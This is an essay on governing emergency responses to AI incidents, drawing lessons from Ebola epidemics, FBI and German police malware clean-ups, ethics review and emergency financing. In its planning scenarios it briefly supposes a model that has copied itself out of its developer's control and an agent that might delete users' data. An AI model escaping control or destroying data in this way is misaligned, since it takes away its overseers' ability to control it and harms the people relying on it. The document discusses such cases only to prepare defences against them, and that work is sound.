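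Kenneally and Dittrich would also decide whether a project needs ethics review by asking whether it could harm people. American rules on research ethics apply to "human subjects", so an engineer studying malicious software might reasonably conclude that the rules don't cover the work. But an experiment on the software that controls a medical implant or a power station could harm people without any human subject taking part.

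Consent is the hardest principle to carry over. Kenneally and Dittrich give the example of a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A researcher can't contact the owners of hundreds of thousands of infected home computers beforehand. An ethics board can waive consent under American rules if four conditions hold:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare.
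- The research would be impracticable without the waiver.
- Researchers inform people afterwards, where appropriate.

Internet providers and other network owners can sometimes consent on their customers' behalf.

These conditions would suit a study that only observes a botnet, but they would rule out many emergency measures, such as cutting off a hospital's software, that pose more than minimal risk. Responders would therefore need a justification closer to that for quarantine than for a clinical trial, namely that the measure is necessary to protect other people and that no gentler one would work.

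Other parts of the document apply more easily to AI incidents. It advises researchers to prepare a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, and to tell service providers when they can't reach every victim. It also says that consent for one purpose isn't valid for another. By that standard, a user who let a company train its models on their conversations hasn't agreed to let investigators read them.

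Kenneally and Dittrich warn that ethics boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt a risky project from review. An AI panel made up mostly of medical ethicists would have the same weakness. The American privacy group EPIC (2012) raised a more basic objection when it told the department to follow existing privacy laws rather than adopt unenforceable principles that gave individuals few rights. This criticism is fair and is the main reason to give an AI panel a veto.

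### Two clean-up operations in 2021

Police forces have already changed software on other people's computers without asking the owners. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange servers, which handle email for many organisations, and installed web shells, small programs that let them return later. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March. By the end of the month, hundreds of American servers still had web shells, despite public warnings and free detection tools.

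In its warrant application, attached to the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant* (2021), the FBI said agents would enter each web shell's password, copy the shell as evidence and send a command that made the server delete it. The FBI had tested the command on its own server, where it affected nothing else, and had briefed an outside expert on the code. It argued that most of the remaining server owners would never remove the shells themselves, because they couldn't find them or lacked the skill.

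Emotet was a much larger problem. This malicious software spread through email attachments, and criminals used it to install other programs, including ransomware. Infected computers contacted the criminals' servers roughly every 15 minutes. According to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), a foreign police force gained access to some of these servers and replaced a file that the infected computers downloaded as an update. The new file made the computers contact police servers instead. Those servers recorded the computers' network addresses but not their contents.

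The police file also contained a timer that shut down the malware on 25 April 2021, three months after the takeover, on the computers that had received the file. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Germany's federal police led this step and that Europol, the EU's police agency, wasn't involved. The German police had earlier explained that they needed to identify the infected systems to secure evidence and let users clean their computers fully.

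| | Exchange servers | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | A federal court in Texas, for 14 days | A German court order, measures under other countries' laws, and a series of US warrants |
| Machines changed | Hundreds | More than 50,000, by the German count |
| Notice to owners | Emails from the FBI, directly or through internet providers, after the deletion | Messages passed through national cybersecurity teams and internet providers |
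| Reach | Servers that appeared to be in the United States | Infected computers throughout the world |

The number of computers in the Emotet operation is uncertain. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and January 2021. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by one of the German prosecutors, puts the number redirected to police servers at more than 50,000. *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (WaterISAC, 2021), a notice for water utilities, says the final command ran on roughly a million. The German figure is probably the most reliable, since the police servers logged each machine. Only about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 infected American computers received the file in its first three and a half weeks, which suggests that WaterISAC's figure is too high.

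Neither operation fully secured its targets. The FBI didn't repair the fault that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious programs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). The Emotet file didn't remove any ransomware that was already on the machines. This restraint limited the risk of breaking something, but it made notifying owners essential, because an owner who wasn't told might keep using a compromised machine.

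### Consent across borders

The FBI limited the Exchange operation to servers that appeared from public registration records and network addresses to be in the United States. Press reports cited in its application put the number of victims worldwide at 60,000 or more, so most of them may have been outside its reach. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names eight countries that took part in the Emotet operation, but the operation sent its file to infected computers wherever they were.

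The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says that the FBI notified authorities in more than 50 countries about web servers that the criminals had used to spread Emotet. The notices weren't requests for permission to change software on citizens' computers, and neither the American court papers nor Bertram's talk mentions any such request to countries outside the operation.

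American owners had slightly more protection. The FBI told the court that foreign police had placed the file and that it was seeking a warrant only "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court later treated the operation as joint. When it applied, three earlier warrants had expired and the file was already on the foreign server. Refusing the warrant would have bound the American authorities but might not have stopped any of the downloads.

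Legal scholars disagree about how far police may go in searching a computer when they don't know where it is. *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web* summarises Ahmed Ghappour's argument that such searches may violate other nations' sovereignty and could expose American officials to prosecution abroad. Under Australia's compromise, *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) explains, investigators need a foreign government's consent to obtain data stored in its territory unless they can't reasonably determine where the data is. That seems workable for a single search, but in an operation on a million computers, responders could usually work out which country most of them were in, and would then need consent from dozens of governments within hours.

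Governments could solve much of this by consenting in advance to a narrow class of measures. For example, a country might allow responders to delete a program that matches an exact fingerprint, but not to read files or install anything. If a country refused, responders would have to leave out its computers as far as they could identify them.

### A three-part review procedure

The procedure below is a design sketch, and no government has adopted or tested it. It deals only with whether a measure is ethically acceptable, and responders would still need legal power to carry it out.

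Responders would write a plan for each of the five kinds of measure, and the panel would review and approve it before any incident, much as Ugandan researchers prepared their vaccine trial between outbreaks. A plan for removing malicious code would require a test on a copy of the affected system, a check by an outside expert, and a first round on a small number of machines. It would also cover how to notify owners of the operation and restore anything that breaks. A plan for suspending a model would list the hospitals and emergency services that use it and what each will do without it.

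Each plan would also define the failures that should halt the measure. Kenneally and Dittrich observe that nobody has settled what a "serious adverse event" is in computer research. Responders shouldn't have to settle it during a crisis, so the plan might list specific failures, such as a server that doesn't restart or an emergency call that nobody answers.

A standing panel would answer requests for ethics review within four hours. Seven members, drawn from a larger pool spread across time zones, would be on call at any time: two security engineers, an emergency doctor, someone who runs critical infrastructure, a privacy lawyer, an ethicist and a member of the public. Nobody could vote on a measure affecting a company in which they had a financial interest.

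Two more seats would go to affected countries. Those the incident has harmed would nominate one member, and those the measure could harm would nominate the other. The two groups may be different countries with opposite interests. If an agent is attacking banks in Brazil, the Brazilian government will want the model switched off at once, while a country whose ambulance service relies on the model may want to wait. Any five members could make a decision if they included the lay member and at least one of the affected countries' nominees.

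The panel could veto changes to other people's computers, the reading of private conversations, the release of an untested tool, and any suspension of an essential service beyond 48 hours. It could also object to a government's request to renew secrecy about a danger. It couldn't stop a developer from switching off its own system for the first 48 hours or anyone from warning another government, because delaying either would usually do more harm than a mistaken decision. If the panel didn't answer in time, responders could take only steps they could reverse.

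A senior official could act before the panel answered if waiting would probably lead to deaths or let the incident spread out of control. The official would first have to record the reasons, and could never use this power to override a veto. The panel would have to review the measure afterwards, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the panel confirmed it.

Germany has chosen a similar deadline. The government's cyber defence bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), lets the federal police delete or change data on computers that are the source of an attack, without the owner's knowledge. In the version introduced in June, police need a court order if this involves collecting data from someone's private system without consent. Senior officers can give the order themselves in an emergency, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. Police must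 later reverse their changes where this is technically possible and doesn't defeat the purpose. Parliament's upper house approved the law in November, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

Having a measure expire after three days does little if its effects are irreversible, as when responders delete files. The later review therefore needs the power to order compensation and to suspend a protocol until it is corrected. Within 30 days, reviewers who took no part in the decision would publish how many machines responders had changed, how many of those had failed and whether the owners knew.

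### Suspending a model for 48 hours

Suppose a widely used model may have a fault that lets attackers take over the agents built on it, and engineers need 48 hours to find out whether it does. The numbers are illustrative, and the example counts only serious injuries.

There is a 20% chance that the fault is real. If it is, leaving the model running for those 48 hours will lead to 300 injuries, and suspending it will prevent 80% of them. The expected benefit of suspension is

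0.20 × 300 × 0.80 = 48 injuries prevented.

Hospitals meanwhile use the model for a million decisions in 48 hours, such as checking drug doses and deciding which patients to see first. Suspending it leads to 20 extra injuries (2 per 100,000 decisions) if the hospitals have practised working without it, and 100 (10 per 100,000) if they haven't.

| Chance that the fault is real | Injuries prevented by suspending | Injuries caused if backups work | Injuries caused if backups fail |
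|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 48 | 20 | 100 |
| 40% | 96 | 20 | 100 |

In every row, the panel should allow the suspension if the backups work and refuse it if they fail. Engineers don't need to agree on whether the chance of a real fault is 10% or 40%, because the answer is the same. The probability would settle the matter alone only if it were below about 8% or above about 42%. If the fault were much more dangerous and could injure 3,000 people, suspension would be right in all three rows, even if the backups failed.

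The quality of the backups is also the only assumption that hospitals can test before an incident. They could switch the model off for a few hours twice a year, with extra staff on duty, and count the mistakes. The panel would then start with a measured figure for the backups and would only have to estimate how likely an unknown fault is to be real.

A partial suspension might be better still. If hospitals account for 5% of the danger, a suspension that exempts them would still prevent about 46 of the 48 injuries and cause almost none in hospitals. But the developer would have to know which users are hospitals. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes an American healthcare organisation that discovered a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into an AI tool. If hospitals don't always know how their staff use AI, a developer's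 list of exempt customers will have gaps, particularly where doctors use personal accounts.

The total number of injuries also doesn't show who suffers them. If half the decisions take place in countries with good backups and half in countries without, suspension causes 10 injuries in the first group and 50 in the second. That makes 60, more than the 48 it prevents. The countries with poor backups may have few doctors and no say over the model, so their nominee on the panel would have good reason to press for an exemption or for emergency staff.

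### Whether fast incidents leave time for review

During the panel's four-hour review, the number of compromised computers can grow by about 60% if it doubles every six hours, or sixteenfold if it doubles every hour. To reduce the harm from this delay, the sketch lets developers stop their own systems without asking and has common measures approved beforehand.

Real operations have also been slower than the objection assumes. More than five weeks passed between Microsoft's announcement and the start of the FBI's warrant, and the German police set their timer three months ahead. A four-hour review would have made no practical difference to either. But these were deliberate police operations against known criminals, and an AI agent that spreads by itself might leave much less time.

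Advance approval helps least with a kind of incident nobody expected. Responders would have no suitable protocol and would be under the most pressure to use the emergency exception. Some of their decisions will be wrong, and a later review can only lead to compensation for the victims and improvements to the next plan.

### Whether a panel would only provide cover

A government that has already decided to act may want an ethics panel mainly to share the blame. The Emotet warrants show this danger, because the American court was reviewing an operation that foreign police already controlled. Ethics committees can also yield to pressure, as WHO's did when it let Ebola trials exclude pregnant women.

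A real veto, fixed terms and published votes all help the ethics panel. Its annual report could list how many proposals it had refused or changed, but a low number of refusals might mean either that responders were careful or that the panel was timid. To find out which, organisers could run occasional drills in which they submit a plan with a serious hidden flaw and see whether the panel notices it.

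Even a brave panel depends on what responders tell it. In the Exchange case, the FBI supplied the evidence that the deletion command was safe, including the account of the expert's briefing. The engineers on an AI incident panel should be able to run the safety test themselves, although a four-hour review would give them time for only a few checks.

Repeated approval can also make an exceptional power seem ordinary. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* relies on the same rule as the Exchange operation, this time for home and small-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had infected. An expert quoted in CPO Magazine feared that hostile states would copy such operations and disguise attacks as clean-ups. The panel could make that disguise harder by publishing a fingerprint of each approved file before responders use it, without revealing what the file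 does. This wouldn't stop an attack, but anyone could later check whether a supposed clean-up had used an approved file.

### Whether medical consent fits software

Patients have a right to refuse treatment largely because it affects their own body. A computer is property, and an infected one may be used to attack other people, so its owner has a weaker claim to be left alone. Critics can fairly say that requiring something like a patient's consent would let one careless owner endanger thousands of strangers.

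In place of individual consent, the procedure above uses other safeguards from medicine, such as independent review, limits on risk, and a duty to tell people what happened. These safeguards make sense for software because the people who approve a measure are rarely the ones harmed if it fails.

The distinction between bodies and property does not hold in a hospital, where changing the software on an infusion pump can injure the patient attached to it. The hospital owns the pump and could consent, but the patient bears the risk and may be unconscious. An internet provider's consent is weaker still, because the provider has its own legal liability to consider. For equipment that keeps people alive, responders should have to reach the hospital and let staff move patients to other equipment first, even if the infection spreads further in the meantime.

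## Turning a declaration into action

An approved emergency plan is useless without the money, staff and legal power to carry it out, and a declaration does not provide any of these by itself. WHO declared the West African emergency in August 2014, but most foreign help arrived months later. In 2026 the declaration and the promises of money both came quickly, but the epidemic still passed 12,000 cases.

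### The late surge in West Africa

Reported Ebola cases rose from 1,711 at the declaration to 9,936 by 22 October 2014, with 4,877 deaths, according to Infection Control Today (2014). On 19 September, the United Nations created its first emergency health mission, the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), which coordinated UN agencies from Accra, Ghana. Its main targets were to isolate 70% of patients and safely bury 70% of the dead by 1 December, but the three countries only partly met them. The mission closed in July 2015, and the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel advised against creating a full UN mission in future health emergencies.

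The response eventually became very large. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) deployed more than 1,400 professionals in the first year and the US military about 3,000 people. MSF had about 60 people working on the outbreak in its first fortnight and over 1,000 by December. The United States had committed $5.4 billion by December 2014, though only 69% of it went abroad as international assistance.

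Much of this help came after the worst was over in Liberia, where cases peaked around September. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment centres American troops had built there had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and that nine had treated none. Building them was a reasonable decision in September 2014, when nobody knew that cases would soon fall, but centres that opened in December were too late for people who fell ill in September.

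### Travel restrictions against WHO's advice

While some governments sent help, others restricted travel. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, found usable information on 187 of the 196 parties to the International Health Regulations. In March and April 2015, 58 of the 187 (31%) had restrictions that exceeded or disregarded WHO's recommendations. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, eight required a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one turned away citizens of the affected countries.

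Some of these measures offered little protection. Afghanistan wanted a doctor's certificate that a traveller was free of Ebola, but the disease can take 21 days to appear, and a test may miss it until the third day of symptoms. Bans can also make an epidemic harder to control. WHO (2014) warned that the economic hardship they cause could increase uncontrolled migration from affected countries. Its regional office for the Americas, PAHO (2026), added that border closures send people to unmonitored informal crossings.

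The declaration itself may have prompted some of the restrictions. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that only two countries had imposed trade or travel barriers before WHO declared the emergency, and that almost half of the countries that ever imposed them did so within about two weeks of the declaration. The pattern held after she accounted for the outbreak's severity and media coverage. WHO's own review committee instead dated most of the serious restrictions to October, perhaps because it counted different measures. If Worsnop's dates are right, WHO officials' fears in June 2014 were better founded than the committee's figures suggest.

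That is a reason to do more to deter unjustified restrictions, but a poor reason to delay a declaration. The IHR allow a country to go beyond WHO's advice if no less restrictive measure would protect it as well. WHO can publish the names of countries that break this rule, but Worsnop notes that it named none during the H1N1 pandemic or the Ebola epidemic, although more than 40 countries ignored its advice each time. WHO depends on the same governments for money. Little had changed by May 2026, when Rwanda closed its border with eastern Congo and the United States barred many foreign travellers within days of the declaration, according to Newswav's *WHO: Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda does not justify travel bans*.

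An AI emergency could provoke similar overreactions, such as a ban on every AI product from the home country of the system's developer. A treaty could require governments to explain such a ban within 48 hours. The explanations, and the names of governments that gave none, could be published automatically so that no official would have to decide whether to embarrass a major donor.

### West Point and the burials

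Force also worked badly inside the affected countries. On 20 August 2014 Liberian soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia with tens of thousands of residents. Days earlier, residents had stormed an Ebola holding centre there, partly because officials were bringing in patients from other areas. The quarantine cut people off from their jobs and markets, and food prices rose. Security forces fired during a protest, and 15-year-old Shakie Kamara died of his wounds. Some residents bribed their way out, which undermined the quarantine. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf lifted it after ten days.

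Burials show what cooperation could achieve. Families in the region traditionally wash and touch the dead, and the bodies of Ebola victims are highly infectious. Early burial teams often took bodies away with no ceremony, and in Monrovia the government ordered cremation, which many Liberians found abhorrent. Some families hid their dead and buried them in secret. In November 2014, when WHO estimated that at least a fifth of infections happened at burials, it published a new burial protocol written with Christian and Muslim organisations. Relatives could now watch, pray, choose a shroud and help dig the grave, while a trained team handled the body.

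Nobody can measure exactly how much the new protocol reduced transmission, because hospital beds and contact tracing were also increasing. But a burial team can't bury a body that a family has hidden, so at least some of the benefit depended on families' consent. Similarly, if a government suspended a popular AI model in an emergency without saying why, some users would turn to unofficial copies or foreign services, where investigators would be even less likely to see what was going wrong.

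### Two ways to pay early

In response to the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO's members created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015 to get money to an outbreak before donors had time to organise. A WHO official can release up to $500,000 from it within 24 hours, and more later, without waiting for an appeal or for a certain number of deaths. But the fund relies on voluntary donations, which in the early years fell well short of the planned $100 million.

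The World Bank chose insurance. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which began operating in 2017, could pay out up to $425 million over three years, including up to $150 million for Ebola and related viruses. Most of the money came from bond investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met the payout conditions. Investors wanted conditions that nobody could dispute, so the contracts relied on published counts of cases and deaths.

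The insurance payout for Ebola was set at $45 million after 250 confirmed deaths, $90 million after 750 and the full $150 million after 2,500. But the insurance would pay only if the virus had also killed at least 20 people in a second eligible country and cases were still increasing. The Congolese epidemic of 2018–20 killed more than 2,280 people, but Uganda had only a handful of deaths, so the insurance never paid.

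The table applies the two conditions on deaths to both Congolese epidemics, although the insurance no longer existed in 2026.

| Condition | Congo, 2018–20 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 250 confirmed deaths | Met | Met, with 6,209 by 2 December |
| At least 20 confirmed deaths in a second country | Not met | Not met, with two in Uganda |
| Payout | None | None |

The same contract would have paid Uganda's neighbour nothing for one of the deadliest Ebola epidemics ever recorded, because Uganda contained the virus.

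The facility also had a smaller cash fund, which the World Bank could spend without meeting the bond conditions. The fund gave the Congo more than $60 million. The insurance did pay about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the disease had reached most of the world. The bonds expired that July, and the World Bank did not replace them.

An automatic trigger is attractive because it doesn't depend on an official who might lose their nerve or worry about offending a government. But this one depended on how far an epidemic had already spread, and the money would have been most useful for stopping that spread. An AI fund could combine the two approaches by letting an official release a small first payment on suspicion alone, then making larger payments automatically once an incident passed a measured threshold. The official could also release more money below the threshold,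 so that a badly chosen condition couldn't block all the help. Before adopting any trigger, its designers should test it on past incidents to see when, or whether, it would have paid.

### A prompt declaration and a growing epidemic

The 2026 epidemic is a good test of what speed achieves alone. WHO declared the emergency two days after the Congo announced the outbreak. Its first advice told the two affected countries to set up an emergency operations centre under the authority of the head of state and to step up contact tracing, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues count roughly $1.9 billion in pledges within about six weeks, faster than in either of the two previous large epidemics. (That includes $518 million for an African Union plan that was still raising money.)

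Cases rose anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the Congo | Average new cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 51 | – |
| 29 June | 1,333 | 32 |
| 16 August | 5,021 | 77 |
| 21 October | 9,552 | 69 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 71 |

The August figure comes from Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026), which reports that the epidemic was spreading faster than any before it. Since then the number of new cases per day has stayed roughly level. Responders seem to have stopped the acceleration without bringing the epidemic under control, although limited testing could also be holding down the confirmed count. In June, CDC modelling estimated a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases within three months if only 20% of patients were isolated and nobody took further measures. Confirmed cases were far below that in September,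 which is weak evidence that the response helped.

Late detection probably did the most damage. WHO's director-general, Tedros, said in August, "It had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up." Confirmed cases doubled about every 25 days between 29 June and 16 August. The epidemic had earlier spread unnoticed for three months, long enough to grow about twelvefold at that rate. Uganda is the best comparison, because it faced the same virus under the same declaration but found its first case within days. In August the Emergency Committee praised Uganda's rapid control of the virus and called the growth in the Congo "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

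Armed conflict helps explain why responders haven't caught up. Health workers need to check on at least 95% of patients' known contacts, but WHO reports weekly rates of only 79% to 84% in October and November. The rate was lowest in North Kivu. WHO blames insecurity, displacement, fear, poor mobile networks and a shortage of transport. Conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018–20 epidemic struck the same two provinces during fighting and caused about 3,400 cases in nearly two years.

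In that epidemic, however, responders had a vaccine and gave it to more than 300,000 people. The lack of one for Bundibugyo virus could therefore well explain the difference. A vaccine matters much less when responders find an outbreak early. In 2012 the same virus broke out in Isiro, in north-eastern Congo. Health workers confirmed the outbreak within days of detection and ended it in about three months, after 59 cases and without a vaccine.

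Cuts in foreign aid are the most disputed explanation for the delay. American aid to the Congo through USAID, the main US aid agency, fell from about $1.2 billion in the 2024 financial year to $715 million in 2025, and only $67 million of that arrived in the last quarter. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, lost its American funding for outbreak preparedness in the eastern Congo in March 2025. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues, who advocate such funding, treat the contrast with 2012 as close to a controlled experiment. That goes too far, since Ituri in 2026 also had active fighting and busy mining routes. They acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove the cuts caused the delay, and the US State Department denies that the cuts caused it.

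If the cuts mattered, they did so mainly by delaying detection, so they shouldn't count as an entirely separate cause. West Africa's epidemic also went unnoticed for about three months, without comparable cuts, and the common tests in the Congo were poor at detecting this virus. The cuts plausibly weakened an already weak system, but nobody has shown by how much. The Congolese health minister, Roger Kamba, offered another explanation. He said the early symptoms of Bundibugyo disease are less distinctive and people stay in their communities longer before seeking care.

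### What a declaration about AI could set in motion

A declaration about an AI incident would have the same limits. It could prompt at least five kinds of action, but each requires governments to arrange something beforehand.

| Action | Who would carry it out | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or restrict a model | The developer, and companies that host copies | A law that lets someone order it, and a list of essential users |
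| Limit access to computing power | Cloud companies | A way to identify the right accounts, and a quick appeal for customers cut off by mistake |
| Warn infrastructure operators | National cybersecurity agencies | A record of which operators use the system |
| Send expert teams | AI institutes and outside specialists | Contracts, security clearances and travel money |
| Help countries without their own experts | Regional hubs and richer governments | Money that donors have already paid in |

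Suspension is the quickest measure, because a developer controls its own servers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives a small example from February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem with the results. But a company can also abandon a voluntary commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve the problem alone. That promise concerned development rather than emergencies, but its withdrawal shows why a government should have the legal power to order a suspension.

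Limits on computing power are useful when the developer has lost control of a model. The model still needs computers to run on, so cloud companies could look for signs of it and close the accounts it uses. This wouldn't stop copies on private machines or on thousands of hijacked home computers. A general cap on AI computing would affect more of those copies, but it would also disrupt hospitals and businesses with no connection to the incident, so it should require much stronger evidence than closing a few accounts.

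Officials can't warn a power company about a faulty model if they don't know the company uses it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports on a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. Investigators often can't tell which system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. The report recommends publicly registering AI systems in high-stakes uses. Even a confidential list of contacts at electricity, water and hospital operators would help in an emergency.

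An international body's emergency declaration would not by itself make any of these actions compulsory under international law. WHO's temporary recommendations don't bind countries, and an AI body's probably wouldn't either. Each government would need a domestic law giving a named official specific powers once the declaration was in force. Otherwise, officials could spend the first days after a declaration working out with lawyers what they are allowed to do.

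### China's plans and their gaps

China has already put AI into its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for monitoring and prevention. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

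The system had a modest test in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national cyber response team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data. Regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. They could act quickly because the state already had authority over those users. They would have had much less control over the same software in another country, such as Brazil.

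*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that the country's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. It proposes that developers decide in advance what they will do when a model gains a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. These plans cover the first two phases. For the third and fourth, the paper offers a shorter list of measures, including suspending models, calling in experts the authorities have already vetted, and investigating failures without seeking to punish anyone. It acknowledges that these later phases need more work.

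### Exchanging plans in advance

Plans that are sensible on their own can fail in combination. Suppose a cloud company will close a suspicious account only when the developer asks, the developer will ask only when its government confirms an emergency, and the government will wait for technical evidence from the cloud company. In a crisis, each would wait for another, and none would act.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry that would expose such problems. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model has copied itself out of a company's control but doesn't seem to be improving itself. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would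 compare the plans for gaps and overlaps and suggest changes. The scenarios could be widely available while the plans remained confidential.

The argument rests partly on experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. Mengesha expects AI companies and governments to behave similarly when they can't see how others will respond. Laboratory games are an imperfect guide to how governments behave, but an official would plausibly hesitate to shut down a domestic company's model without knowing whether other countries will do the same.

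The proposed registry could start without a global agreement, either within one country or between two friendly ones such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Others could join later if their procedures were compatible. Mengesha also warns that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, that companies might influence the choice, and that organisations might file impressive plans they had no ability or intention to carry out.

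One suggestion is that companies deposit money and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. This risks repeating the mistake in the World Bank's insurance, because a company with money at stake would choose a trigger that is almost impossible to meet. The authority would have to review the triggers as well as enforce them. Simply exchanging the plans would be cheaper and would probably provide most of the benefit.

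### Practising the response

The only way to find out whether a filed plan works is to use it. Participants in the Athens discussion concluded that AI response capacity often exists "on paper only". Staff have forgotten their training or never had any, and nobody has tested the lines of communication. By contrast, exercises are compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear power. The Future Society recommends that developers demonstrate their ability to respond before they release a high-risk system, and that regulators organise exercises involving several organisations. It also suggests automatic circuit breakers to halt a system that passes a set risk threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. These ideas had notable support in the discussion, but there was no consensus on them.

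A useful exercise would measure how long each step took, from the first message until the model stopped. Some exercises should begin without notice, at night or on a public holiday. Organisers could rerun a real case such as the Medicare breach, starting with the developer's email. They could also remove a key person halfway through or give two countries conflicting evidence. Countries with few experts should also take part, since a plan to help them is of little use if nobody knows whom to call.

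Exercises take staff time, and a smooth one can also make people overconfident. Publishing at least a summary of what failed would help, and an exercise in which nothing failed was probably too easy.

### Ending an emergency

WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless they are extended, so its officials have to look at the evidence again. WHO extended its August 2014 recommendations in September and reviewed them again in October. It ended the emergency in March 2016. In November 2026 it decided to continue the Bundibugyo emergency and changed its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The new ones call for faster trials and for safer injections in health facilities, where the virus was spreading.

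National emergency powers need the same limit. Liberia declared a 90-day state of emergency in August 2014. President Sirleaf let it end in November although people were still catching Ebola, and the response continued without it. For an AI emergency, the declaration might last 90 days once a committee had confirmed it, while powers to suspend models or restrict computing would expire after 14 days. To renew a power, a government would have to show that the power was still needed, not just that the incident was still serious.

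The declaration should also state what would end it. For a fault in a widely used agent, it might end once most registered operators have installed the repair, no related incident has occurred for 30 days, and defences against any stolen copies are working. If some copies could survive for years, officials should hand the remaining risk to ordinary regulators rather than keep emergency powers in force indefinitely.

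Funding should continue after the emergency is declared over. Total aid to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone from wealthy donor countries doubled between 2013 and 2015, then fell quickly after the epidemic ended. If funding depends on an emergency declaration, officials have an incentive to prolong the declaration, as WHO's committee did in the Congo in February 2020. A separate recovery budget, agreed at the start and lasting perhaps two years, would remove much of that incentive and pay for better detection before the next incident.

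An independent review should begin as soon as the emergency ends. Its members shouldn't have taken part in the response, and they would need access to the developer's and governments' records. They should ask whether each measure worked, whom it harmed and which countries imposed unjustified restrictions. Engineers are more likely to speak openly if the review doesn't assign blame, but it should still name the organisations that need to make changes. Governments and developers should have six months to publicly accept or reject each recommendation. The reviewers should also examine a few incidents for which nobody declared an emergency, to check whether officials missed one.
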